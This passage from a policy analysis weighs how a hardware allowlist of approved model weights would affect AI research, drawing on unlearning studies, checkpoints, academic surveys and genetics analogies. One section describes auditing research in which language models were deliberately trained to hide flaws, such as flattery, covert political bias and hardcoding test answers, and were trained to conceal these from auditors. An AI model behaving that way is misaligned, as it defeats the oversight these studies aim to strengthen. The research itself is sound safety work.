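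The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics. It soon stopped working, even when the new training text was harmless and unrelated to biology. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, and none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

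O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and tested 11 of them in the main part of the paper. Running four attacks on each of the 11 would produce 44 more sets of weights, not counting the runs on harmless text. A weight check would prevent any of these from being reloaded. The approved-training rule would have stopped the project at the start, because every filtered model was trained from random weights.

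Allowlists could make tamper-resistant models unnecessary, but only once nearly all capable chips enforce the list, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take years. Until then, anyone with an older chip could still run a tampered model, so protection would have to come from defences built into the model.

### Model organisms

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that is convenient to study. AI researchers use the term for a model that they have deliberately given a known flaw. They need such models because the flaws that worry them most, such as hidden goals, are hard to study in ordinary models. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. If researchers have planted a flaw, they can check whether the auditor finds it.

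The largest collection of this kind comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and chose 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user. Another quietly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

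- For "transcript distillation", they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which another model acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- For "synthetic document fine-tuning", they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who discover the behaviour in a fictional AI system. They then told the model, in its standing instructions, that it was that system.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the flaw when asked. A model with a real hidden goal might not, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to reveal the flaw, again using two methods. One used only good examples, in which the model revealed nothing. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples to avoid, and the models it produced revealed the flaw less often. The full set has 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They also trained versions of these models from a second base model, Qwen 3 14B.

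The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. With ordinary conversation only, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

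Tools that look inside the model helped less, and one form of steering made the auditor perform worse. Some of these tools still helped the auditor find things that conversation had missed. When one model was biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that rely on prompts alone.

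The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models trained with documents and the milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. On this hardest group, the auditor did worse with most of the tools than with conversation alone. Researchers who tested their tools only on the easier models would have overestimated them, so an allowlist with a few approved organisms would be a poor substitute for the freedom to make new ones. Researchers also need separate organisms for developing a tool and for testing it, and Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for development.

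All of these flaws came from narrow fine-tuning, so they may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is another reason to build organisms in new ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the same point, using models with planted biases in clinical questions. Three tools for looking inside the model helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias. Audits that used only prompts and answers succeeded much more often on organisms that tended to put their bias into words. An audit's result therefore depends partly on how the organism happened to turn out.

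Researchers can also use organisms to test a training procedure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds to see whether training a model to be more consistent strengthens or weakens its existing bad behaviour. Such an experiment creates one set of weights for the organism before the procedure and another after it. Each additional variant of the procedure adds another set.

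An authority that approves only safe models would have to refuse most of these models, because their makers designed them to fail. Faster or more generous reviewing would not help. Some organisms hide their flaws, and a safety test that passes one of them has missed a flaw that somebody planted on purpose. A test that works properly would keep these organisms off the list, so outside researchers couldn't use them to look for weaknesses in other tests.

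The authority could make an exception after the researchers explained what they had done. But an ordinary allowlist entry applies to every chip that accepts the authority's signature, so approving a secretly disloyal model for one laboratory would approve it for everyone. An entry that worked only on one laboratory's chips would avoid this, but it would in effect be a research licence. Some model organisms are harmless enough for the ordinary list, such as an AuditBench model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The authority would still have to decide case by case which flaws are too dangerous to study.

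Researchers could also avoid creating new weights by giving an approved model hidden instructions to act out a flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with a version of Claude to produce their training conversations, and both kinds of check would allow it. But the flaw is then in the instructions rather than the weights. Such a model would be a weak test for any tool that looks for traces of training, and researchers could learn little from it about whether further training removes a flaw or only hides it.

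### New architectures

A network's architecture is its design, meaning which calculations it performs and in what order. A new architecture has no approved version, because its weights do not exist until somebody trains it. It also needs a new program to run. A weight-and-code check would block both the weights and the program, and the approved-training rule would prevent anyone from training it.

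Model designs are still changing quickly. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies 59 publicly documented releases from 14 model families by how they carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Most language models have long done this with attention, which draws on all the earlier tokens. Several recent ones combine attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size and so need less memory for long texts. A Qwen model from August 2026, for example, has three recurrent layers for every layer of full attention.

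Researchers can't tell whether a mixture of attention and recurrent layers works without training a model that uses it and comparing that model with the alternatives. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model of this kind. It did better than two purely recurrent models on every group of tasks in the comparison, and about as well as another mixed model that had trained on 2.5 times as much text. These useful results didn't exist until the model was trained, so an authority that wanted evidence about its behaviour before allowing the training would have had none.

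To develop a model for publication, researchers also train many others that nobody will use again. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, based many decisions about Olmo 3 on much smaller trial models, which they used to choose between mixtures of training data. Under an allowlist, each trial model would need approval before a researcher could save it and load it for a proper test, even if it only showed that an idea did not work.

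### Checkpoints and training dynamics

Researchers who study how a model acquires its abilities need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues for releasing more than finished models because final weights alone cannot support many kinds of research.

The classic collection is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for this purpose. It has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained once on a large public collection of text and once on a version with most duplicates removed. All the models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order. Biderman and colleagues saved the weights before the first of each run's 143,000 steps, after every thousandth step, and at ten more points in the first 512 steps, when the model changes fastest. Each of the 16 models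 therefore has 154 checkpoints, for a total of 2,464 sets of weights.

Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to study how a model's accuracy depends on how often the relevant terms appear in its training text. After step 65,000, a little less than halfway through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about common terms than on questions about rare ones. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern. Researchers with only the finished models could have seen the pattern, but they would have needed the earlier checkpoints to find when it arose.

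They also returned to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The new models showed less gender bias on the test they chose. This is stronger evidence about the effect of training data than a comparison of two unrelated models, because almost everything else stayed the same. The experiment requires both an unapproved checkpoint to start from and new weights at the end.

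An authority might approve only a few checkpoints of each model to save work, but the choice of checkpoints could change a study's results. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) traced internal features of Pythia models through training. In the version with one billion weights, 24.1% of the features rose early and then faded. Repeating the analysis on the same model without the checkpoints from before step 256 reduced the figure to 0.02%, because the early checkpoints had influenced which features the analysis found. The paper suggests that a similar gap in the available checkpoints may explain why it found few such features in OLMo 2.

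Pythia's models are old and weak, so some questions need newer checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) investigates how models learn to reuse labels that appear earlier in a prompt. Across eleven checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, the ability to copy a repeated label came first, then the ability to hold back a label that didn't apply, and finally the ability to find the right label for a new item, which the smaller model never acquired. The paper also tested a Pythia model, which did no better than chance at any stage and so revealed nothing about the order. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows ten checkpoints of the smaller OLMo 2 model and finds that examples of the same task relied on the same parts of the network most often very early in training, and much less often later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) asks whether such changes happen at the same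 time in three architectures, which requires checkpoints from all three.

Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, along with the training data and code, for models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open projects. Training the larger model and turning it into a reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 GPUs, which they estimate cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Few university groups could repeat this, so most depend on the checkpoints these projects publish.

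Published checkpoints are probably the easiest new weights for an authority to accommodate, because it could approve a whole training run at once and let software add the thousands of hashes to the list. Early checkpoints are also less capable than the final model, and the first is just random numbers. Under the approved-training rule, researchers could run them without approval. Some of the work may not need a controlled chip. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with only 14 million weights, and ran its models on either a laptop or a data-centre machine. New training runs are harder to accommodate, as are experiments that resume training from the middle, like the one with pronouns.

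### Approving models or approving projects

The burden of approval depends on how many models a study needs and whether its researchers know in advance which ones. For example, an unlearning study might test 8 methods, with 5 settings for each, on 2 base models, and repeat each run with 3 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so using several shows how much of a result is luck. The study would create 8 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 240 sets of weights.

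This is a realistic size, close to the 216 tuning trials in OpenUnlearning. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tests 14 unlearning methods with three model sizes, three amounts of material to forget and three seeds. Testing every combination would produce 378 sets of weights, but the study does not cover them all. It also tests several kinds of relearning on the models, with up to seven different amounts of training.

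Suppose that the 240 models come in ten rounds of 24, and that the results of each round determine the settings for the next. If the authority takes 14 days to review each batch, the reviews add 10 × 14 = 140 days. The researchers can't apply for all 240 models on the first day, because the later models don't have hashes yet and nobody knows which settings they will use. If relearning tests produced new weights that needed their own review in every round, the delay would double to 280 days.

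The 14 days are an assumption. An automatic test might take one day, which would reduce the total delay from 140 days to ten. The researchers could also do other work while they waited, so they would not lose all of that time. But the delay grows with the number of rounds, and exploratory studies have the most rounds.

With approval per project, the authority would review the plan once and then allow any weights that the project produced.

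| | Approval per model | Approval per project |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ten, covering 24 models each | One |
| Delay if a review takes 14 days | 140 days | 14 days |
| Delay if a review takes 1 day | 10 days | 1 day |
| Unexpected result leads to a new variant | Another review | No review if the plan covers it |
| What the authority can examine beforehand | The finished weights | The researchers' plan |

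Reviewing a project would probably take longer than reviewing a batch of models, since the authority would have to judge weights that do not exist yet. But in a study with ten rounds, a 14-day review of each batch would add 140 days in total, so a single project review would cause less delay unless it took longer than that.

A plan can also mislead the reviewer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* made one flawed model by training it only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed. The model then agreed with users even when they were wrong. A reviewer who checked the training data would have found nothing false in it.

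Approval per project would also require the chip to recognise a project's weights by some means other than a hash, because a hash does not reveal which project a model belongs to. The authority could approve a training program, and the chip could sign whatever weights that program produces. This might suit a company that fine-tunes models on its own documents by a standard method, but it would work badly for an unlearning researcher, because she is trying to improve the training program itself and may rewrite it several times a week. For her, the chip would have to accept any weights, and the authority would have to rely on its judgement of the people using the chip.

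## How much would research lose?

No model allowlist appears to be in force anywhere, so nobody has measured how much one harms research. The evidence is indirect and concerns what scientists need from a model, what computers they have, and how genetics changed when scientists gained free access to mice and DNA sequences that companies had controlled.

### What researchers need from a model

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what a researcher can reliably learn from a closed model and from an open-weight one. A closed model here means a product such as ChatGPT, which takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. The researcher runs an open-weight model herself and can see the probability it gives every possible next token. The table shows the paper's conclusions.

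| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if researchers can overcome the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, given the versioning and credit assignment problems | Yes |
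| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, given those two problems and the information restriction problem | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; the researcher may also need training data or code |

A closed model is enough when a single success settles the question. If the model writes a proof, a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the model. Claims about how a model usually behaves, or why, are harder to support because of the three problems in the table.

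A company can change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. Performance differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

An allowlist would partly solve this problem, because each hash identifies one exact set of weights, but it could also make the problem worse. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store a copy of any open-weight model they study, in case it becomes unavailable. If the authority later removed that model from the list, the stored copy would not run on a controlled chip.

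The credit assignment problem arises because a closed product contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product is good at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the language model or the calculator is responsible. With open weights, a researcher can run the language model alone. But an authority that controlled the program as well as the weights might approve a model only in combination with a particular filter, and the researcher then couldn't study the model without it.

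The information restriction problem is that a model's text output reveals little of what the model computes. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model's predictions are consistent with basic physics. She could give it a sentence about a camper who has no pillow and stuffs a sweater with something instead, then compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. But the model might write a different word, and asking it to state the two probabilities doesn't help much because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that reports the probability of whichever word the user chooses, and of none that reveals its activations.

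A weight-and-code check with an ordinary text program would therefore leave a researcher with open weights in much the same position as the user of a closed model. She couldn't see the model's probabilities or activations, though she would know exactly which version she had. A check on the weights alone would preserve most of the right-hand column of the table, except in the last row, where some of the research needs checkpoints or repeated training runs with different random seeds.

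Michaelov and colleagues make an argument about which conclusions are valid, but they do not count how many studies depend on open weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models and so has an interest in making this claim. However, the framework is mainly about the dangers of open weights, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues accept that malicious users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

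### Which models and computers do academics use?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability research. For each paper, they recorded the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model it studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and guessing gives about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no open-weight model that scored above 40%, although much better ones were available by then. Some of the scores are estimates based on similar models.

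They suspect that engineering and equipment were part of the reason. Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open-weight model, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. A researcher also has to split the model across several machines and adapt her code to the split version.

These figures are out of date, because the survey covers papers from 2024 and earlier and small models have improved a great deal since. More recent studies in the previous sections used models ranging from a 14-million-weight Pythia to the 70-billion-weight Llama behind AuditBench, but these few examples can't replace a new count. The 184 papers also come from one field, so they don't show how much AI research as a whole depends on open weights.

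*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries about their computing equipment. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and better-equipped ones could keep four for weeks. One professor's college had no computing cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090 cards.

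The four cards in that desktop have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. A 70-billion-weight model needs 140 gigabytes without compression, so it would not fit. Four A100s, the data-centre GPUs that many respondents used, have 320 gigabytes and could hold it easily, but even eight could not hold Llama 3.1 405B uncompressed.

About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Most said they would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware. The preference for small models is therefore partly due to limited computing resources, and the 184 papers don't show that researchers have no use for large ones.

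Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models. About 57% used them to analyse models, and 17% trained models with fewer than a billion weights from scratch. A weight check would obstruct both fine-tuning and training, so if these answers are even roughly typical, it would affect most academic AI groups, including many that do no interpretability research.

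Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only 50 people, recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so the respondents may not be typical. The percentages also describe researchers rather than research, so someone who fine-tunes one model a year counts as much as someone who does it every day.

Allowlist delays would be longer for researchers who share GPUs. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for them, and another said the waits were much longer before deadlines. In the ten-round unlearning study from the previous section, one-day reviews added only ten days. But if the researcher gives up her GPUs during each review and then queues for three days to get them back, the total delay is 10 × (1 + 3) = 40 days, or 10 × (14 + 3) = 170 days with 14-day reviews. She could avoid the queue by keeping the GPUs idle during reviews, but her colleagues would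 have to wait.

An allowlist would also stop ordinary university groups from training billion-weight models from scratch, just as they are becoming able to afford it. Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia model of that size on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate, from timing a few steps, that four A100s could now repeat the run in 18 days with the same training settings but more efficient software. Two newer H100s would take about as long and cost around $60,000.

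### What happened when scientists gained access to engineered mice?

Surveys of current research practice can't show what researchers would do under different rules. Looking at a science in which the rules did change can help show this.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice. The Onco method inserts a gene that makes a mouse prone to a disease such as cancer. The Cre-lox method switches off a gene in one chosen tissue or organ. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes the licence DuPont required, which very few scientists or institutions signed. Scientists had to report their progress every year, could not freely share mice with colleagues, and had to give DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product.

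Some scientists used the mice anyway. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, announced it would distribute Onco mice without a licence. But most scientists were wary of being sued, and no open supplier offered Cre-lox mice. The alternative, making a new type of mouse, took at least 18 months.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, then negotiated two agreements with DuPont. They let academics get Cre-lox mice from July 1998, and Onco mice from July 1999, under a simple, free licence. The agreements did not affect "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have deleted a gene. The University of Utah held the patent on the method for making them but had never enforced it.

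Murray and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of access. Scientists who create a new type of mouse publish an article describing it, and later users normally cite that article. They tracked citations to more than 2,000 such articles. About a tenth described Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described mice that the agreements did not cover.

The method is called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose that citations to the average Cre-lox article rise from 10 a year to 11 after the agreement, while citations to the average knock-out article fall from 10 to 8 as interest fades. The average Cre-lox article gained only 1 citation a year, but without the agreement it would probably have lost 2, as the average knock-out article did. The better estimate of the agreement's effect is therefore 1 − (−2) = 3 citations a year.

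Citations to the affected articles rose relative to the others. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) reports that a 2008 draft of the mouse study put the increase at 20% to 40%. The new citations came mostly from scientists and institutions that had not cited that article before.

Research topics changed too. Murray and colleagues counted keywords that had never before appeared in work citing a given mouse. Such keywords usually become rarer as an article ages, because later studies tend to cover similar ground. *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the final published study, reports that new keywords became more frequent for Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements but kept declining for knock-out mice. The summary suggests this is because a laboratory that already has the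 mice can keep publishing in its own speciality, but a newcomer with an unusual idea will hesitate to pay a high price for an experiment that may fail.

The source of the extra citations also differed between the two methods. Scientists could already get Onco mice, at some legal risk, and after the agreement the extra citations came mainly from applied journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and their extra citations came mainly from basic research journals. A chip that blocks a model from loading is more like the Cre-lox case, which suggests that basic research would suffer most. This is weak evidence, though, because it compares only two methods.

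Citations are an imperfect measure of research. A scientist who switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would raise the estimated effect without adding to the total amount of research. The growth in new keywords is harder to attribute to such switching, because it suggests that the mice reached people with different questions.

### What happened to genes that a company controlled?

Williams studied a temporary restriction on human genome data. The publicly funded Human Genome Project, which posted its results online within a day, was racing a company called Celera to sequence the genome. Celera published a draft in 2001. It sold access to its data and required a licence for commercial use until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it finished doing in 2003. Celera controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data for a time.

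She compared these genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, which is still about 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank less and remained more than a fifth of the average.

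She then used two comparisons that do not depend on Celera's genes resembling the others. The first followed each gene over time and found that publications about it increased once it became free. The second looked only at Celera genes, of which 1,047 became free in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes became free a year later, so the timing was close to random. From all her tests together, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

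The genes that waited the extra year soon attracted as many new publications per year as those that became free in 2002. But in 2009, when the data end, they were still less likely to have a known link to a trait. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had permanently set back research on them by a full year.

Celera let academics use its data free of charge for non-commercial research, but Williams found reasons to doubt that this exemption worked well. One scientist told her she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistributing the data prevented her from sharing it with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped their work would lead to a product, so they could not be certain that it counted as non-commercial. Williams's estimates show that a rule can deter people it formally permits to go ahead, but they combine academic and commercial work, so they don't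 show how much of the decline came from academics.

### How far does the comparison hold?

DuPont's and Celera's restrictions had nothing to do with safety. That matters more for weighing an allowlist's benefits against its costs than for predicting how scientists react when they need permission to use a tool.

AI research seems likely to lose newcomers too, and the loss could be worse than in biology. A biologist who wants to try an engineered mouse has to obtain, house and breed it, even if the mouse is free. A student can download an open-weight model and have a first result the same afternoon. A month's wait for permission adds little to the time a mouse experiment takes, but it makes up nearly all the time needed for a quick test on a model. Many such tests lead nowhere, and people will not fill in an application for each one.

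The range of research questions would probably narrow for the same reason. An authority can most easily approve experiments that resemble earlier ones, such as fine-tuning by a standard method. This could happen even if the authority approved many models, as long as most were variations on designs it already understood.

Waiting for permission would also delay AI research, and the lost time could be harder to make up than it was in genetics. Geneticists could begin the same work a year late because a human gene was as interesting in 2003 as in 2002. AI researchers who wait a year may find that developers have moved on to another architecture. Some of their questions would still matter, but knowing about a safety flaw in a particular model is most useful while people are using it.

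In other ways, the allowlist looks milder than DuPont's terms, which applied to every experiment on its mice. A weight check would still let researchers probe, steer and patch approved models, so those who do this work might notice little change. An authority could also clear published checkpoints quickly, since files are much easier to process than mice.

On the other hand, DuPont and Celera relied on the law, which people can break. Biologists passed Cre-lox mice to one another informally, and the Jackson Laboratory openly defied DuPont. These workarounds let some research continue before the agreements, so the measured effect is the difference between partial and full access. A chip would prevent such workarounds unless its owner defeated the hardware. Celera's customers also knew that the data would be free within two years, whereas an allowlist has no obvious end date.

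Substitution is the hardest difference to judge. Williams warns that scientists may have moved from Celera's genes to other genes, in which case total research fell by less than 20% to 30%. Celera controlled only 6% of genes, so they had many others to study. Under an allowlist on all new chips, researchers who wanted to create new weights would have no unrestricted models to switch to. They could study approved models, do theoretical work, or leave the field. Some of that other work would be valuable, but it would not answer their original questions.

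A simple formula shows why none of this yields a percentage for AI. Let a be the share of research that needs unapproved weights or programs, d the share of that research which the rule would stop, and r the share of the stopped work that researchers would replace with something equally useful. Then

loss = a × d × (1 − r)

Suppose that an allowlist affects 60% of research (a = 0.6). If the chip stops a quarter of that work (d = 0.25, the middle of Williams's range) and researchers replace half of what they lose, the net loss is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%. If the chip stops all of the affected work and researchers replace none of it, the net loss is 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6, or 60%. Nobody has measured any of these three numbers for an allowlist. Exemptions and licences would reduce d by an amount that depends on how they worked in practice.

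The formula also wrongly treats all research as equally valuable. An allowlist that stopped 10% of AI research would cause a modest loss if that 10% consisted of minor improvements to chatbots, but a serious one if it included most of the work on model organisms and unlearning, which exists partly to make AI safer. Both fields depend on new weights, so an average for all AI research would understate how much they would lose.

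### Could AI companies do the work themselves?

Supporters of an allowlist could accept all this and reply that the important research would continue inside AI companies. An authority would already need some way to let developers run unapproved models, since they have to train and test a model before anyone can approve it. Companies also have far more chips than universities. Two of the largest interpretability projects in the earlier sections, Anthropic's study of Claude's internal representations and Google's Gemma Scope 2, came from companies.

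This reply is largely right for closed models. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Claude or GPT today, so they would lose little there under an allowlist. The companies could also continue to build model organisms and test unlearning methods, and they would be better equipped than a university to do so with the largest models.

Experience in genetics suggests that they would not cover everything. Celera could have done all the follow-up research on its genes itself, and it did develop several products. Williams suggests that its scientists did not know how to develop every possible use, because the relevant ideas were scattered among other people. The mouse study supports her view, since most of the additional citations after DuPont's restrictions ended came from scientists who had not been using those mice.

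Companies also change their plans, as Google DeepMind did when it made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A university group that disagrees can still train its own autoencoders. If training them were limited to companies, a few research managers might end this line of work before anyone had shown that it was a dead end.

Independent testing matters even when a company's researchers are honest and competent. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in a good result, and it decides which results to publish. Tse and colleagues list checking developers' claims against a model's actual behaviour among the main benefits of open weights. Outsiders can also attack an open model with the same tools that criminals would use, which is a more realistic test than sending questions to a company's server. A company could invite outsiders to test its model, but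 it would choose who they were.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than concealment, and other groups are often better placed to find them. OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions and did very well on many tasks. Researchers at first credited much of this success to its training objective, a contrastive loss. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, later experiments that changed one thing at a time showed that this credit was exaggerated. They put the delay in correcting this at three years, and argue that the field meanwhile committed to one approach too early.

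Researchers at Google ran the experiments that corrected the record, so a rival company can sometimes do the checking that outsiders would otherwise do. But rivals have little reason to re-examine each other's less profitable results, and few companies can afford to. The correction also required training new models for comparison, so access to CLIP alone would not have been enough.

The same is true of much replication. The simplest kind is to rerun the original program on the original weights and see whether the numbers match. A weight check allows this if the weights are on the list, but such a rerun mainly catches reporting errors. More thorough tests change part of the setup. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can depend on the hardware, the software version and how coarsely its weights are rounded. A researcher who wants to know whether a result survives different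 rounding needs another version of the file, which has a different hash.

An authority could make some of this easier by adding a study's models to the allowlist once the researchers had published them. Others could then repeat the reported tests. But anyone who suspected that a result came from a lucky random seed would have to train the models again with different seeds, and the chip would not load the retrained models.

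## Could small models and small computers be exempted?

An authority could spare much academic work by exempting whatever seems too small to be dangerous, such as short training runs, small groups of chips, or models with limited abilities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives numbers for the first two. Applying them to an allowlist is an extrapolation, because the treaty limits training and does not list approved models. But the numbers show which studies each exemption would free.

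### Exempting short training runs

The treaty bans training runs from 10²⁴ FLOP and supervises those from 10²² FLOP up to that limit, so smaller runs need no approval. For further training of models that existed when the treaty began, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

A common rule of thumb gives the computation for a planned run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes 2, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the version with 1.4 billion weights needed about 6 × 1.4 billion × 300 billion = 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and would be exempt. Only the two largest of the eight Pythia sizes exceed the limit and would need approval, including the 12-billion version, which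 needed 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP each, would also need approval.

To get a training run approved under the treaty, a laboratory must submit all its training code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the facility. The run may use only techniques on an official whitelist, so a researcher could try a new architecture on small models but not on larger ones until the technique was listed. The treaty also restricts research at any model size that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI, so an architecture that greatly reduced computation could lose the exemption even for small models.

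Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens, or 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is about 1/2,400 of the threshold, so the exemption would cover most research on unlearning and model organisms.

An exemption would also allow the misuse that an allowlist is meant to prevent. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights to teach them dangerous biology, they used about 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to restrict that fine-tuning would also restrict the training of even the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights and is too weak to hold a conversation. Training that model took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, ten times as much as the fine-tuning.

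This is less of a problem for the treaty, which aims to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using already released weights. They aim only to prevent large modifications, while an allowlist also has to deal with small ones.

The authority could also count the base model's original training. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no fine-tuned version of that model would be exempt. But fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the total, so the rule would then be a rough limit on the strength of the base model.

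### Exempting small clusters

The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are about as fast as 50 of the older A100s. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs at a time, which might seem well below the limit.

However, the limit applies to the whole cluster, not to each user. Chips count together if they are in the same place or share a fast connection, so three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit. A professor with four gaming cards in a desktop computer would be exempt, but a student using four GPUs in a large university cluster would not.

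Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit their limits on training. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the cluster. The cluster would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At that speed, training the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model would take about two days, and fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model would take less than five minutes. Real runs would be slower, but the fine-tuning would still be quick.

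An exempt cluster of sixteen H100s could also run almost any published model, including one altered to do harm. At 80 gigabytes each, the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, argues that governments can leave inference alone only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. If one appeared, they might have to ensure that chips ran only approved models, and they would need to monitor even small clusters that could run the dangerous model. The exemption for small clusters would therefore probably end in the same situation that would justify an allowlist.

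### Exempting weak models

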